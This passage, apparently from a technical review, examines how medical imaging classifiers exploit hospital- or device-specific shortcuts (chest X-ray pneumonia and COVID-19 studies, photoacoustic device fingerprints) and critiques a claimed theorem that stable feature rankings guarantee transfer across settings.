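
Decker and colleagues mention that Amazon's and Google's monitoring services treat changes in feature importance as a possible sign of falling performance, but object that it is unclear when this works. The example of the two hospitals supports this objection. For the classifier that copies the lesion, I(f;C) falls from 1 bit to 0.760 at hospital B, although the lesion is just as reliable there. Conversely, if half the images at a third hospital had the mark but the mark was unrelated to illness, I(f;S) for the classifier that copies the mark would still be 1 bit, so the measure would show no change.

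### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

The best-known evidence from real hospitals is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network at Indiana University. In the records, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

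The researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from these two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the higher score came from recognising the hospital. Ranking patients only by where their X-ray came from gave an AUC of 0.861. Given the prevalence of pneumonia at each hospital, knowing the hospital provides about 0.15 bits of information about pneumonia in the combined test images. It provides 0 bits in the Indiana images, since they all come from the same place.

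Tested on one source at a time, the network had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so it didn't necessarily do worse at Indiana than at the hospitals it had learned from. The AUC of 0.931 depended on mixing the sources, and the network would not have performed that well at any single hospital.

In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues tested this explanation with five groups of 20,000 patients. Each group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and drew half its patients from each of the two sources. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources. The table's values in bits follow from the pneumonia rates.

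| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Bits the source carries | AUC, same sources | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% / 5% | 0 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.028 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.048 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.028 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.048 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks' scores on the familiar sources rose with the imbalance, which is strong evidence that they used the source. The result also shows how much a few hundredths of a bit can matter when a disease is rare. It is less certain that the imbalance made the networks worse at Indiana. The scores there fell, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

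Removing one obvious mark would probably not have helped. Another network identified the source of over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to indicate left and right, but on average 36 of 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the NIH almost with certainty. A "site" can also be a single department. Within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, where pneumonia was less common.

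The standards for a positive diagnosis also differed. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Labels from a second hospital may therefore describe a slightly different condition, and that alone can change predictive power.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive and negative X-rays from different collections, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data, with positive images mostly from scientific publications and negative ones from the NIH. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same collections, but lost half of their predictive performance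 on images from Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set showed a similar drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues then altered the images. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the networks' predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests the networks used the patient's position.

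The difference in position was present in both datasets. The networks' ability to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam also carried over between datasets, so these could serve as shortcuts at both sites. A classifier can therefore pass a test at another hospital by using a shortcut that both hospitals share, and its reliance values might also agree between the two. For example, if hospital B sent patients who looked ill to a particular machine, as hospital A does, the mark copier would have the same high scores at both.

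DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared at the other site, and some of the remainder may come from shortcuts that both sites share. Their conclusion is plausible, but they didn't measure how much the shared shortcuts contributed.

Some differences between sites affect the whole image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for differences in contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings. They randomly divided 46,894 normal X-rays into two classes, changed the contrast or sharpness of one class, and trained networks to tell the classes apart. The images showed no disease, so the networks could learn only the change. They then applied these networks to COVID-19 datasets. If a network could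 separate the positive from the negative images, contrast or sharpness predicted the diagnosis in that dataset.

In COVIDx, a public dataset, the detectives separated positives from negatives with an AUC of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 in three other datasets. Zhang and colleagues also trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on images from Henry Ford Health, which had collected its positives and negatives at the same hospitals over the same months.

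| AUC by training data | Same source | University of Wisconsin | BIMCV (Spain) | MIDRC (many institutions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The classifier with the perfect score was nearly useless at other sites, while the one with the modest score worked about equally well at all of them. The comparison shows that performance can carry over between sites when positive and negative images come from the same places. It doesn't show how much of the difference is due to contrast and sharpness, because the two training sets probably differed in other ways too.

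### Two devices of the same model

The networks in these X-ray studies are now several years old. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (June 2026), Bender, Knopp and colleagues reported a similar effect between devices of the same model. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue produces when it absorbs the light. The researchers used images of the calves of 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. All the images came from two devices at one hospital in Erlangen, Germany, so the study does not compare hospitals.

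Each device left traces in its images, such as streaks from broken sensors. Bender and colleagues corrected the images and used the normalised Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which is near zero for unrelated variables, to measure how strongly they still depended on the device. The corrections reduced this dependence from 0.440 to 0.189. Dependence on the disease was only about 0.04, so even the corrected images reflected the device more strongly than the patient's health. A network given all the recorded wavelengths could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0, or 0.98 from patches three millimetres wide.

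The researchers then trained networks to detect the disease while varying the correlation φ between device and disease. They always used 96 people, half of them ill and half on each device. At φ = −0.5, three quarters of the people on the first device were healthy and three quarters of those on the second were ill. At φ = 0.5, these proportions were reversed. In the appendix, *Supplementary*, Bender and colleagues give the AUC for each combination of training and test correlation.

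| Training φ | Test φ = −1 | Test φ = −0.5 | Test φ = 0 | Test φ = 0.5 | Test φ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| −0.25 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

A weak correlation between the device and the disease was enough to make the AUC depend on the test set. At φ = −0.25, where the device carries only 0.046 bits about the disease, the AUC ranged from 0.87 to 0.59. The confidence intervals are wide because the test sets were small, but the pattern is consistent. Bender and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on the device because it was much easier to recognise than the disease.

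The table also shows that mutual information can be the same at two sites even when the direction of the relation reverses, because it has no sign. The device carries 0.189 bits about the disease at both φ = −0.5 and φ = 0.5, but the AUC of the network trained at φ = −0.5 falls from 0.82 to 0.52. A hospital that compared only the mutual information would miss this change, so a comparison between sites should also include the counts.

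Training on balanced data (φ = 0) largely removed the effect. Those networks still encoded the device in their early and middle layers, but their performance hardly depended on the correlation in the test set. Balancing meant leaving out some patients, which is a drawback when there are so few. The two devices were also different versions of the same device model, so differences between identical devices may be smaller.

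None of these studies compares information-based reliance values for one classifier across many sites. They compare AUCs between hospitals, or dependence on a device within one hospital. Fomin's retention scores for malicious prompts perhaps come closest, because they show how much a feature's weight depends on any single dataset. But a weight isn't an amount of information, and each score comes from comparing separately trained classifiers. The calculations for hospitals A and B show that reliance values can change a great deal between sites, but these studies don't show how much the values usually change.

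### Do stable rankings imply transfer?

Even if the values change between sites, the ranking of features might be more stable. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, claim that a model will transfer to a new setting if models trained in the two settings rank the features similarly. According to their theorem, if the rank correlation ρ between the two rankings is positive, the expected loss of performance is at most some decreasing function of ρ.

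The proof has four steps:

1. It assumes that some group of features has the same relation to the target in every setting.
2. It argues that if the two rankings agree, both models give similar weight to these lasting features.
3. It bounds the loss of performance by αD, where α is a constant and D = Σ φ_j D_j. Here φ_j is the importance of feature j in the first model, and D_j measures how much the distribution of that feature differs between the settings.
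4. It states that D decreases as ρ increases, so the bound does too.

A third hospital shows why this doesn't work. As at hospital A, half its patients are ill and the lesion is equally reliable. But the mark is reversed and appears on 95% of healthy patients and 5% of ill ones. The assumption in the first step holds, because a visible lesion means an 85% probability of illness at both hospitals.

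An ideal classifier trained at either hospital adds up one weight for each cue. The lesion's weight has a size of 1.73 and the mark's a size of 2.94 at both hospitals, and only the sign of the mark's weight differs. Shoeibi and colleagues measure importance in linear models by the size of the weights, so the rankings are identical and ρ is 1. Yet the classifier from hospital A, which is 95% accurate there, would be 5% accurate at the third hospital.

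The second step fails because the two models agree on a shortcut, not on the lasting feature. The third fails because the bound is for covariate shifts, and here the relation between mark and illness has changed. Each cue appears in half of the images at both hospitals, so every D_j is zero and the bound allows no loss. The fourth step has no derivation, and the formula for D doesn't contain the second model's ranking. The stated theorem doesn't follow from the assumptions, though Shoeibi and colleagues say they intend the theory as intuition and not as a rigorous guarantee.

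Their experiments also provide little support. The models predict how strongly 251,955 RNA transcripts in human cells respond to Cas13d, a protein that cuts RNA. The target is a fixed score based on the change between day 2 and day 7. The table shows the rank correlation between a linear model's predictions and the target, first with the original scores and then with scores the researchers recalculated to rule out leaks from the test data.

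| Training and test data | Original scores | Recalculated scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same cells, day 2 | 0.442 | 0.205 |
| Another cell line to these cells, day 2 | 0.399 | −0.205 |
| Day 2 to day 7 | 0.008 | 0.064 |

With the original scores, the model transferred between cell lines but not over time. The features' correlations with the target were also more stable between cell lines than over time, which fits the claim. With the recalculated scores, however, transfer between cell lines failed as well. Part of the original pattern may also come from the way the target was built, because a score that subtracts the day 2 value will tend to correlate negatively with day 2 measurements regardless of the biology.

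The models had at most two features, a transcript's abundance and its rank by abundance, which contain nearly the same information. A rank correlation between two orderings of two features can only be 1 or −1, so it is a very coarse measure of stability. The paper describes the correlation over time as "moderate", but a single comparison of two features cannot produce a moderate value. Shoeibi and colleagues also checked whether performance was worse when the features' correlations with the target changed more. The correlation between these changes and performance was −0.239 for the linear model and −0.478 for a random forest, but with only six pairs of settings, neither is close to statistical significance.
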